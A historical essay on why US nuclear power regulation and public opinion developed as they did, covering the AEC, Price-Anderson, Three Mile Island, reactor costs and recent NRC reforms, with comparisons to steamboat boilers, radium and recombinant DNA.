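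The AEC held the hearing but let construction continue, and in 1959 it confirmed the permit. A federal appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, ruling that the AEC had to settle the safety question before construction began. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling seven to two in June 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote that the law left the full safety finding to the operating licence, and that the company had built at its own risk and might lose all its money. Unlike Vance, who had taken the technology's promise as a reason to proceed, Justice William O. Douglas saw its power as a reason for more caution. In his dissent, he called nuclear fission "the most awesome, the most deadly, the most dangerous process" anyone had conceived.

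The reactor first ran in 1963. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium sheet blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The sheet belonged to a lining that engineers had added late in the design to protect the vessel if fuel melted. The operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The plant took almost four years to restart and closed for good in 1972.

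Brooks had predicted this kind of surprise quite accurately. A prototype might have revealed the loose sheet in a remote desert instead of near two cities, but it might equally have had a different fault. The accident stayed inside the plant, as the AEC's staff had expected of any accident they thought credible.

### Who would pay for a disaster?

The companies planning reactors thought a catastrophe was very unlikely, but they would not risk their survival on that belief. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that an accident could cost more than a company or its insurer was worth. Hudson Searing of Consolidated Edison said in 1956 that his company would build its plant near New York but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. In 1957 McCune threatened to stop work on a reactor near Chicago if Congress did not act. Holifield complained that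 the industry had demanded to be let in and was now "putting their big toe in the water".

Insurers formed three pools and offered about $60 million of cover for each reactor. No other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million. To decide how much the government should add, Congress needed an estimate of the damage a reactor accident could cause, and the estimates grew quickly.

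| Estimate | Heat output of reactor | Share of radioactive products released | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libby's testimony, May 1956 | 100,000 kilowatts | All | $50 million to $200 million |
| AEC's clarification, June 1956 | About 400,000 kilowatts | All | $130 million to $600 million |
| WASH-740, March 1957, worst case | 500,000 kilowatts | Half | $7 billion |

WASH-740, a study that Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the AEC, considered accidents at a hypothetical large reactor about thirty miles from a city of a million people, with fuel that had been in use for 180 days. In the mildest case, the containment building held and nobody died. In the worst, half of the radioactive products escaped and the weather carried them towards people. WASH-740 estimated that this would kill about 3,400 people and injure 43,000, and that the authorities might have to restrict farming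 or other land uses over as much as 150,000 square miles.

The study assumed that the safety systems had already failed, so its worst case was not a forecast. Experts consulted for the study put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. These were opinions, since no large reactor had run long enough to provide statistics. The AEC published the study, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency hid the danger to protect atomic energy's reputation.

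Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. The government would pay up to $500 million for damage beyond what private insurance covered, and the Act capped the total liability of everyone involved at the sum of the two, about $560 million. That was about a twelfth of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Congress could vote more money after a disaster, but victims had no guarantee of it. According to Mazuzan and Walker, James Ramey, staff director of the joint House and Senate committee that oversaw the AEC, suggested the $500 million as the halfway point between nothing and a billion. The AEC had asked for no limit because it thought any figure would be arbitrary.

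Searing's refusal to load fuel is better evidence of what executives believed than any speech about the atomic future, because it could have left his company with an expensive, idle plant. But it doesn't show that they secretly expected an accident. If the chance of a $7 billion loss was one in 100,000 a year, the average cost was $70,000 a year for each reactor, which a large utility could easily have paid. The difficulty, as executives openly told Congress, was that one accident could bankrupt the company and its insurers together, and that nobody could check the odds.

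Holifield argued in a dissent that the law would encourage companies to take risks with public safety. The cap did weaken one reason for caution, because a utility paid nothing more once damage passed $560 million. But the utility would still lose its reactor, and the private insurers still had $60 million at stake. Early on, the insurers' representatives had told the AEC that strict safety standards were "absolutely necessary" if they were to insure reactors.

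The Act also increased public scrutiny of reactor licensing. Senator Clinton Anderson, still angry about Detroit, attached amendments that gave the advisory committee a permanent legal role, made its reports on licences public and required a hearing for every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

### Emergency cooling and the end of the AEC

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of these were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, but companies had experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

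Larger reactors changed the safety problem. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay, and if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, that heat can melt the core. In smaller plants, experts were confident that the containment building would hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force accepted that containment might fail in a large plant. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core with water after a pipe broke.

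Nobody had tested such a system at a realistic scale. The AEC had been planning a reactor for such tests since the early 1960s, but poor management, a change of design and budget cuts kept delaying it. Over the objections of its advisers and regulators, the AEC also took money from this and other safety research to pay for breeder reactors, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, said could provide "an essentially unlimited energy supply". This is stronger evidence than the Detroit permit that atomic promises weakened safety work, because the AEC knew it needed the test results for plants that utilities were already building and still put the money into a future reactor.

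In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the model's broken pipe without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the calculations that engineers had used to show that real cooling systems would work. It did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size and layout.

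The AEC tried to keep the tests secret from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. According to Walker, it did so because utilities were short of power and complaining about slow licensing, opponents were challenging new plants, and Seaborg was asking President Richard Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. Still, the rules limited the heat a reactor could produce and would make some utilities run their plants at lower power.

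The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules vague and meaningless, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC's hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days. The final rule made changes that Walker describes as small but important, so the interim rules had some value even though they were hasty.

By then the AEC had a new chairman, James Schlesinger, who told industry leaders in October 1971 not to expect the agency to fight their political and commercial battles. He said that promoting nuclear power had been justified when the industry was young, but that the AEC should now act as a referee. Critics still compared having one agency promote and regulate nuclear power to letting a fox guard a henhouse. A shortage of experts had justified the single agency in 1954, but this was no longer a strong argument. In 1974 Congress abolished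 the AEC and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development to a separate agency. Nixon had asked for the change during the energy crisis that followed the Arab oil embargo, partly because he hoped it would speed up reactor licensing.

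## Did broken promises turn the public against nuclear power?

In the mid-1970s, far more Americans supported nuclear power than opposed it. By the end of the 1980s, most opposed building more reactors. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, attributed this shift to accidents, a growing mistrust of institutions, and the industry's misrepresentations, including its promise of cheap electricity. The historian Spencer Weart has argued that people feared reactors largely because they associated them with the bomb.

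### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines and a far longer human lifespan. Before making these predictions, he said that a serious government body should not indulge in prediction, but that he felt free to do so as a private person.

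Strauss most likely meant fission, though nuclear power's defenders later said he had meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the AEC was then studying in secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion claim. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned fission reactors. A few days later, a radio interviewer asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", and he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

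Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, someone would have to pay for the power station and the wires. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion". The science reporter William Laurence took it more seriously and repeated it in the *New York Times* and in a book.

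Critics later routinely quoted the phrase "too cheap to meter" against the nuclear industry. In 2003, the chairman of the industry's trade association complained that the quotation had "plagued" it since the early days. The anti-nuclear group WISE International uses the heading "Too cheap to meter becomes too expensive to build" in *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*. But the phrase's later fame is weak evidence that people in the 1950s expected free electricity, or that they turned against reactors when they did not get it.

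### The rush to order reactors

A low price did more than Strauss's forecast to sell reactors. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The industry called this a "turnkey" contract because the utility would only have to turn a key to start the plant. According to Walker, General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to stimulate the market. Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told President Lyndon Johnson that the contract was an "economic breakthrough".

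Westinghouse responded with turnkey offers of its own, and the two manufacturers lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped making them. The price was a sales tactic and did not cover the cost of building a plant, but utilities had taken the contracts as a sign that nuclear power could compete with coal.

Utilities had other reasons to buy nuclear plants. They had begun to share power through connected grids, so a company could build a very large plant and sell the electricity it did not need. Manufacturers said that larger plants would produce cheaper electricity, and reactors did not pollute the air as coal did. Nuclear plants made up 17 per cent of the generating capacity that utilities ordered in 1965 and 49 per cent in 1967. Philip Sporn, a retired utility president, called this surge in orders the "great bandwagon market".

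By the time Oyster Creek started running in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. The builders' cost estimates proved far too low. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241 per cent more than planned.

According to WISE International, American utilities ordered more than 200 reactors after the turnkey plants and never completed half of them. The last orders of the boom came in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have ended the boom, although it made recovery harder.

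### Why did reactors become so expensive?

Engineers usually expect a product to become cheaper as they make more of it. They express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. For 107 American reactors, Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate a learning rate of minus 115 per cent, meaning that the cost of a new kilowatt rose to 2.15 times its previous level each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Even when builders repeated a standard design, the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four designs they examined.

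Researchers disagree about whether nuclear costs rose because of the technology itself or because of conditions in the United States. *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) calculated the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors and argued that anyone forecasting very different costs for new plants should justify the difference. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and colleagues, 2016) examined 349 reactors in seven countries. It found much milder increases in many places and falling costs in some, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

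In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argued that the original study chose data selectively and ignored problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built in one night. If a plant costs $1 billion before interest, the builder spends the money evenly and loans cost 8 per cent a year, the total with interest is about $1.2 billion if construction takes five years and $1.6 billion if it takes twelve. Overnight costs therefore omit much of the expense that delays add. They are still useful for comparing the cost of construction itself, and the objection does not explain why some countries did better than others.

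Reactor costs began to rise before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs stopped falling and began to rise quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. The accident may have made the increase steeper. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, says that costs "went through the roof" after the accident for the third of American reactors that were then under construction.

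Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one Westinghouse nuclear plant design into 61 parts. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. In 1988, a government database listed likely reasons for the increase. New safety rules and designers' reactions to them came first, but the list also included rework, inflexible quality requirements and low morale. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of management problems such as missing tools and crews getting in each other's way.

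### What happened at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at a reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted before anyone understood the problem.

The containment building held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Walker calls this encouraging news for reactor experts, who also learned that the emergency cooling worked once the operators let it run. But regulators had concentrated on the danger of a large pipe breaking, whereas a minor fault and a series of human errors had destroyed the core. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports or passed on the warning.

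The accident also made earlier reassurances look doubtful. In 1975 a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen concluded that reactors posed very small risks compared with fires, dam failures and other hazards. Critics said the study had missed many ways an accident could happen, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its full support for the study's summary.

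### What the polls show

Americans have long been more willing to support reactors in general than to live near one. The table combines local figures from Gallup's review of its early polls, Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, and Gallup (2026).

| Date | Pollster | Against a nuclear plant in their area | Not against, or in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | Gallup | 45% | 42% |
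| October 1978 | Harris | 56% | 35% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | Gallup | 60% | 33% |
| June 1986, after Chernobyl | Gallup | 73% | 23% |
| March 2001 | Gallup | 63% | 34% |
| March 2007 | Gallup | 59% | 40% |
| March 2026 | Gallup | 53% | 45% |

The questions varied, so small differences mean little. Even so, most of the increase between 1976 and 1979 seems to have come before the accident. When another poll repeated Harris's question shortly afterwards, the answers had hardly changed.

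The accident had a clearer effect on whether people wanted more reactors anywhere in the country. According to Resources, supporters' lead fell from 26 percentage points in October 1978 to 1 point just after the accident, then recovered to 12 points by January 1980. Yet the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30 per cent. Pollsters could also shift opposition to new plants by 40 points by changing how strongly the question assured people of safety.

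In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, lost control of a reactor during a test after turning off its safety systems. The explosion spread radioactive material across much of Europe because the reactor had no containment building like those in America. Rosa writes that the disaster turned the American public from ambivalent to firmly opposed. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa says that Chernobyl had little effect, and that opposition had grown earlier in the decade, along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Gallup's local figures can't show which account is right, because they include no poll between 1979 and 1986.

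The meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 had a surprisingly slow effect on American opinion. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts support for nuclear energy at a peak of 62 per cent in 2010, and supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015. By 2016 support had fallen to 44 per cent. Gallup attributed the drop less to fear of accidents than to cheap oil and gas, which made reactors seem unnecessary.

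Perceived need may also explain why support for new plants did not fall right after Three Mile Island. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* says that support took three years to drop, by which time the energy crisis of 1979 had passed. Bisconti polls for the nuclear industry, but independent polls also find people more willing to accept reactors when electricity is scarce. During California's blackouts in 2001, 59 per cent of residents in one poll supported more nuclear power.

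### Images older than the reactor

Weart's *Nuclear Fear* (1988), revised in 2012 as *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, traces the public's ideas about radiation through newspapers, films and fiction. In a 1991 bulletin of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, Weart recalled finding pictures of exploding planets from about 1901, long before anyone had split a uranium atom. At the start of the century, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy were discovering that radioactive elements turn into other elements, a change alchemists had hoped to produce in metals. Writers soon imagined both death rays and ideal cities running on atomic energy.

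The plots were older still. Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited* describes a pattern Weart noticed, in which an arrogant scientist, like the magician of earlier tales, releases a power that nobody can control.

Weart thinks that fallout connected these images to reactors. In 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini Atoll irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. People learned to fear an invisible poison that could travel anywhere, and Weart argues that they later transferred some of their fear of nuclear war to power stations. Some psychological evidence supports this. The American Physical Society (APS) describes studies in which people pictured a typical reactor accident as something like the aftermath of a nuclear war. Early official studies of worst-case accidents may have encouraged those pictures.

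Gordin (2012), in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a review of the revised book, objects that the connection with the bomb was practical as well as symbolic. Reactors make the plutonium for warheads, and the AEC built weapons while it promoted power stations. So people who linked nuclear power with the bomb were partly right, though an ordinary power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb.

The bomb helps explain why people rated nuclear power so high for dread even though they knew it killed few people in a normal year, but it is less helpful in explaining when opinion turned. Walker finds that the few polls on nuclear power in the late 1950s were highly favourable, even though bomb tests were in the news. The first widespread protests against reactors came in 1963, after years of argument about fallout, and helped stop two projects, one in New York City and one near California's San Andreas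 fault. But reactor orders soared in the following years. Rosa's link between weapons in Europe and opposition to nuclear power in the early 1980s fits Weart's argument better, although the economy and energy prices were changing at the same time.

### Losing trust in the AEC

The AEC gave its critics plenty to criticize in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Seaborg had said nuclear power looked like "Mr. Clean" beside coal, but reactors released enough warm water to harm fish in some rivers and lakes. The AEC said it had no legal power to regulate anything but radiation, and it opposed bills to extend its authority unless coal plants faced the same rules.

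In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, calculated that if every American received the maximum permitted dose of radiation, it could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought this far too high, and the limit applied at a plant's boundary, so the whole population could not receive that dose. But the charge was hard to dismiss because the two critics were insiders.

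Other setbacks were the AEC's own fault. In 1970 it announced a permanent store for radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine without studying the geology properly, and it had to abandon the site two years later. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". After one debate, a student said of a radiation expert from a government laboratory, "Dr. Bond sounds good but we can't believe him." The student didn't believe Bond because he worked for the government, and by then the Vietnam War had made many Americans distrust officials of every kind.

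These disputes came before the Three Mile Island accident and before most of the measured rise in opposition, so loss of trust fits the timing better than the accident does. Ambivalent environmentalists became firm opponents of nuclear power during the dispute over warm water. But local opposition grew during the first four years of the NRC, the separate regulator Congress created, which suggests that the AEC's promotional role was not the main problem. After the accident, the public was about evenly divided on the NRC's performance, while consistent majorities accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of hiding the danger.

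The broken promise of cheap power seems to have mattered more to utilities than to the public. The disputes Walker describes were about fish, cancer, waste and emergency cooling, and hardly ever about electricity bills. No poll from the period seems to have asked people whether they felt cheated on price. High costs led utilities to stop ordering reactors, but claims that nuclear power was clean and safe probably did more than the promise of cheap power to lose public support, because critics could try to disprove them. The AEC itself, however, never said that accidents were impossible.

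### Did fear make the rules too strict?

Many supporters of nuclear power argue that frightened voters pushed regulators into setting stricter rules than the danger justified. Their best evidence is the number of deaths per unit of electricity produced. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A terawatt-hour supplies roughly 100,000 American homes for a year. If strict rules made utilities burn coal instead, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented. In *Death Rays*, Weart gives a figure of about 30,000 deaths from the extra air pollution after Japan and Germany shut down reactors.

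Fear did influence some rules. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed cutting its limit on radioactive releases from power plants to about 1 per cent of the old level, partly to reassure the public and weaken its critics' case. Radiation specialists protested. But most plants already released less than 3 per cent of the old limit, so the cut was less demanding than it sounds.

Fear could also stop a finished plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each reactor, and New York State refused to help prepare one for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The utility eventually agreed never to operate the plant commercially.

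The low death rate comes from plants that had to follow the rules, so it does not show that the rules were unnecessary. The accident at Three Mile Island would have been much worse without the containment building. The death rate also leaves out other harm, such as the loss of the land around Chernobyl that people had to abandon. A fair test would compare the cost and benefit of each rule, since some may have saved lives cheaply while others achieved very little.

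Regulation clearly made reactors more expensive, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the cost of containment buildings from 1976 to 2017 and attributed roughly 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and checks that slowed the work. They attributed another 30 per cent or so to research and redesign, some of it for safety, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. The first figure is therefore not the full cost of regulation. It also should not be applied to a whole plant, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 or 4 per cent of the total in 1976 and 1987.

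### A regulator told to encourage reactors

The argument that nuclear rules are excessive has recently gained ground in Washington. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the commission to reform. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes licensing changes proposed under his order to refocus on encouraging new nuclear development. The commission remains responsible for safety, but the order revives part of the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974.

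The 1971 limits on releases were an early version of ALARA, the principle that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal maximum. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026). The legal maximums would stay the same, and facilities would have to take stronger precautions as doses approached them. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "We're just removing the ambiguity." In late August the commission was still preparing to abandon the rule, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

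Regulators now have decades of operating records, which the AEC lacked when it approved the Detroit reactor in 1956. But those records come mostly from large plants, so they are less useful for judging the small new designs that the changes are meant to speed up.

Officials are in a hurry partly because data centres for AI need so much electricity. Trump wants to quadruple nuclear production, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have pledged to help expand it. Public support had recovered before the latest changes. Gallup found 61 per cent in favour of nuclear energy in March 2025, while *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025), which counted nobody as undecided, reported 72 per cent. In March 2026 a record 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*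 (2026).

The data centres themselves are less popular than nuclear plants. In the same survey, 71 per cent opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that when Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources the centres use, especially water and energy, and far fewer mentioned AI itself.

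## Would regulation have come sooner without the hype?

Railways, electric light, aeroplanes and reactors all caused great excitement, so comparing them only with each other can't show how lawmakers treat a dull machine. Steam boilers allow a better test, because similar boilers powered both admired steamboats and ordinary factories. Radium and genetic engineering allow another comparison, since both came with extravagant promises but met very different responses.

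### Exploding steamboats

In June 1816, a boiler burst on the steamboat *Washington* in Ohio and scalded several of the crew to death. Over the next three decades, 185 boats blew up on western rivers and 45 elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

For years nobody knew why boilers exploded. Some engineers blamed careless crews, and others thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into explosive gas. After an explosion at Memphis killed about sixty people in 1830, the Treasury gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia association of scientists, manufacturers and craftsmen. The federal government had never paid for private research before. The Institute's experimenters watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up boilers in a quarry. They found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently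 as a sudden one, and that adding water to a hot boiler lowered the pressure.

In 1836 the Institute sent Congress a draft law and its findings on boiler explosions. The draft set a minimum thickness for boiler plates and required inspectors to test each boiler with water at three times its normal pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks in such a test instead of exploding.

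The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not agree until after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April, killing at least 150 people. The law took effect 73 days after the explosion, about as quickly as Parliament acted after Armagh.

But the new law omitted nearly all the Institute's technical advice. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, explains that inspectors only had to find a boiler "fit for use". The owner paid them five dollars per inspection, and a captain could look for the most lenient inspector along the route. In ten years, prosecutors brought only eighteen cases. The law also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have set off some explosions.

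A second law, in August 1852, created salaried inspectors who tested boilers under pressure and licensed engineers and pilots. A board of nine supervising inspectors could write new rules as it learned what worked.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, measured the effect of both laws on the western rivers. Their yearly figures average 23 explosions per billion person-miles in the five years before 1838 and 10 in the five years after it. But the rate had been falling since the 1820s, and they found no effect of the first law beyond that trend. The rate averaged 8 from 1848 to 1852 and dropped to about 2 in the next five years. Their estimates imply that if the old trend had continued, boats would have had about 22 explosions in 1853 instead of 5, and about 10 in 1860 instead of 6. So the second law seems to have sped up safety improvements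 that would partly have come anyway.

Better pumps and gauges also spread around 1850. But Langlois and colleagues tested for a sudden drop beginning in 1848 or 1850 and found no clear sign of one, which makes the law the more likely cause. The law did not end the danger, however. In April 1865 the overcrowded *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers going home from prison camps.

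### Why Congress waited

The historian John Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that Americans wanted government to help industry but not restrain it, until the explosions changed their minds. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper on the same laws, calls doubts about Congress's constitutional power the most serious obstacle to regulation. Mashaw finds the evidence for this weak. Burke wrote that steamboat owners had told Treasury investigators the government had no right to interfere, but the Treasury's report says only that the owners would not cooperate. Members of Congress hardly mentioned the Constitution when they passed the two laws.

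The recorded objections to steamboat regulation were mostly practical. A House committee doubted in 1832 that Congress knew enough to specify how to build a boiler. Owners argued in 1840 that steamboats were getting safer anyway and that sailing ships lost far more lives. Technical ignorance is a good explanation for the delay before 1836 but a poor one afterwards. Even the 1852 law was less advanced than French rules of 1823, which the Franklin Institute had published in translation.

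None of these objections depended on awe of steam power. Enthusiasm for steamboats may even have brought the law sooner by leading more people to travel on them. Travel on the western rivers grew almost twelvefold between 1825 and 1838. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that yearly deaths from explosions rose from about 30 to about 280, even though travel became safer per mile. Congress was responding to the number of deaths and to individual disasters, and there would have been fewer of both if fewer people had traveled.

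Rules for factory boilers came much later. Massachusetts became the first state with a full legal code for building boilers in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. By then, steamboat inspectors had been testing boilers for more than fifty years. If glamour were the main cause of delay, factory boilers should have had rules before steamboats did.

The comparison is imperfect because factories came under state law and their explosions mostly killed workers. But those differences suggest better explanations than hype. Mashaw notes that a single explosion in a factory or on a locomotive never killed as dramatically as one on a crowded boat. Locomotives were glamorous, and Congress did not require federal inspection of their boilers until 1911.

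### Radium and the law on medicines

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. It gave off light and heat with no visible fuel, and newspapers soon described it as an endless source of energy and a cure for almost everything. Doctors used it successfully against some tumours, which made the wilder claims easier to believe.

From 1917, factories in New Jersey and later in other states hired young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint. Supervisors taught them to shape the brush between their lips, so they swallowed a little paint each time. The body treats radium much like calcium and stores it in bone. By 1924 several painters had died, some after their jaws decayed. That year a Harvard team hired by the U.S. Radium Corporation blamed the paint, but the company withheld the report and gave state officials a misleading summary. In 1925 Harrison Martland, a county medical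 examiner, published proof that the workers' bodies were radioactive.

The most urgent remedy was for painters to stop putting brushes in their mouths, which cost almost nothing. Suing was difficult because New Jersey law generally gave injured workers two years to do so, and radium disease often took longer to appear. Five painters sued anyway, and in 1928 the company settled for $10,000 each, a pension of $600 a year and medical costs. The federal government did not publish safety limits for radium painting until 1941, and they were advisory.

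Wealthier people drank radium on purpose. Eben Byers, a steel executive and former amateur golf champion, began taking a radium tonic called Radithor in 1927 and drank perhaps 1,400 bottles. He died in March 1932 with much of his jaw gone, and the story made headlines across the country.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could do very little about Radithor. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 punished false labels, such as those on "radium" tonics that had no radium in them, but Radithor contained the radium its label promised. A 1912 amendment covered false claims of a cure, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. In December 1931, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Radithor's maker to stop its advertising, but the Supreme Court had ruled earlier that year that the commission had to show harm to competing businesses, and that harm to customers was not enough.

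The FDA's supporters introduced a stronger bill in 1933, and the agency put Radithor in a travelling exhibition of dangerous products. Makers of patent medicines fought the bill for five years. In autumn 1937 more than a hundred people, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an ordinary antibacterial drug that its manufacturer had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The following June, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

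Hype clearly harmed radium's customers, since it was the reason they bought the tonic. It explains the delay in regulation much less well, because the same gap in the law protected sellers of ordinary medicines, and Congress finally closed it because of one of those medicines.

### The scientists who paused

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium that copied it. They hoped to make bacteria produce insulin and to create crops that needed no fertiliser, but they also worried about what might escape from the lab. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut, but dropped the idea after colleagues objected.

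In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Researchers seem to have obeyed, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

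So biologists could make great promises for a technology and restrain it at the same time. Restraint was easier than it had been on the rivers because few laboratories did the work, their staff would have been the first to fall ill, and the NIH could withdraw their grants. They also had little invested yet. Genentech, the company that made the first human insulin from bacteria, started two months before the guidelines and did not sell shares to the public until 1980.

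The guidelines were also weaker than a law because they did not bind private companies. When members of Congress proposed legislation in 1977, many biologists lobbied against it. None of the bills passed, and the NIH began relaxing its rules the next year. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that self-policing by experts is never enough and that new technologies need continuing democratic oversight. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already insisted on some democratic oversight. Their city council halted the riskier experiments in 1976, and a panel of local citizens reviewed the safeguards before work resumed.

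Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism made in those years. The safeguards may have prevented an accident, or the danger may have been small all along.

### When a disaster produces a law

The table compares the cases on features that might explain the response better than excitement does.

| Case | Promised benefit | Who was harmed | Visibility of harm | Cost of the remedy | Organised opposition |
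|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Fast travel and trade | Passengers and crew | Sudden, often in port | Moderate | Boat owners, though some western owners wanted better inspection |
| Radium dials | Watches that glowed in the dark | Young factory workers | Slow and easily misdiagnosed | Almost nothing | Employers |
| Radium tonics | Health and energy | Paying customers | Slow, then one famous death | Loss of the product | Patent medicine makers |
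| Recombinant DNA | New drugs and crops | Nobody known | Imagined in advance | Delay and secure laboratories | Weak in 1974, stronger once Congress proposed laws |

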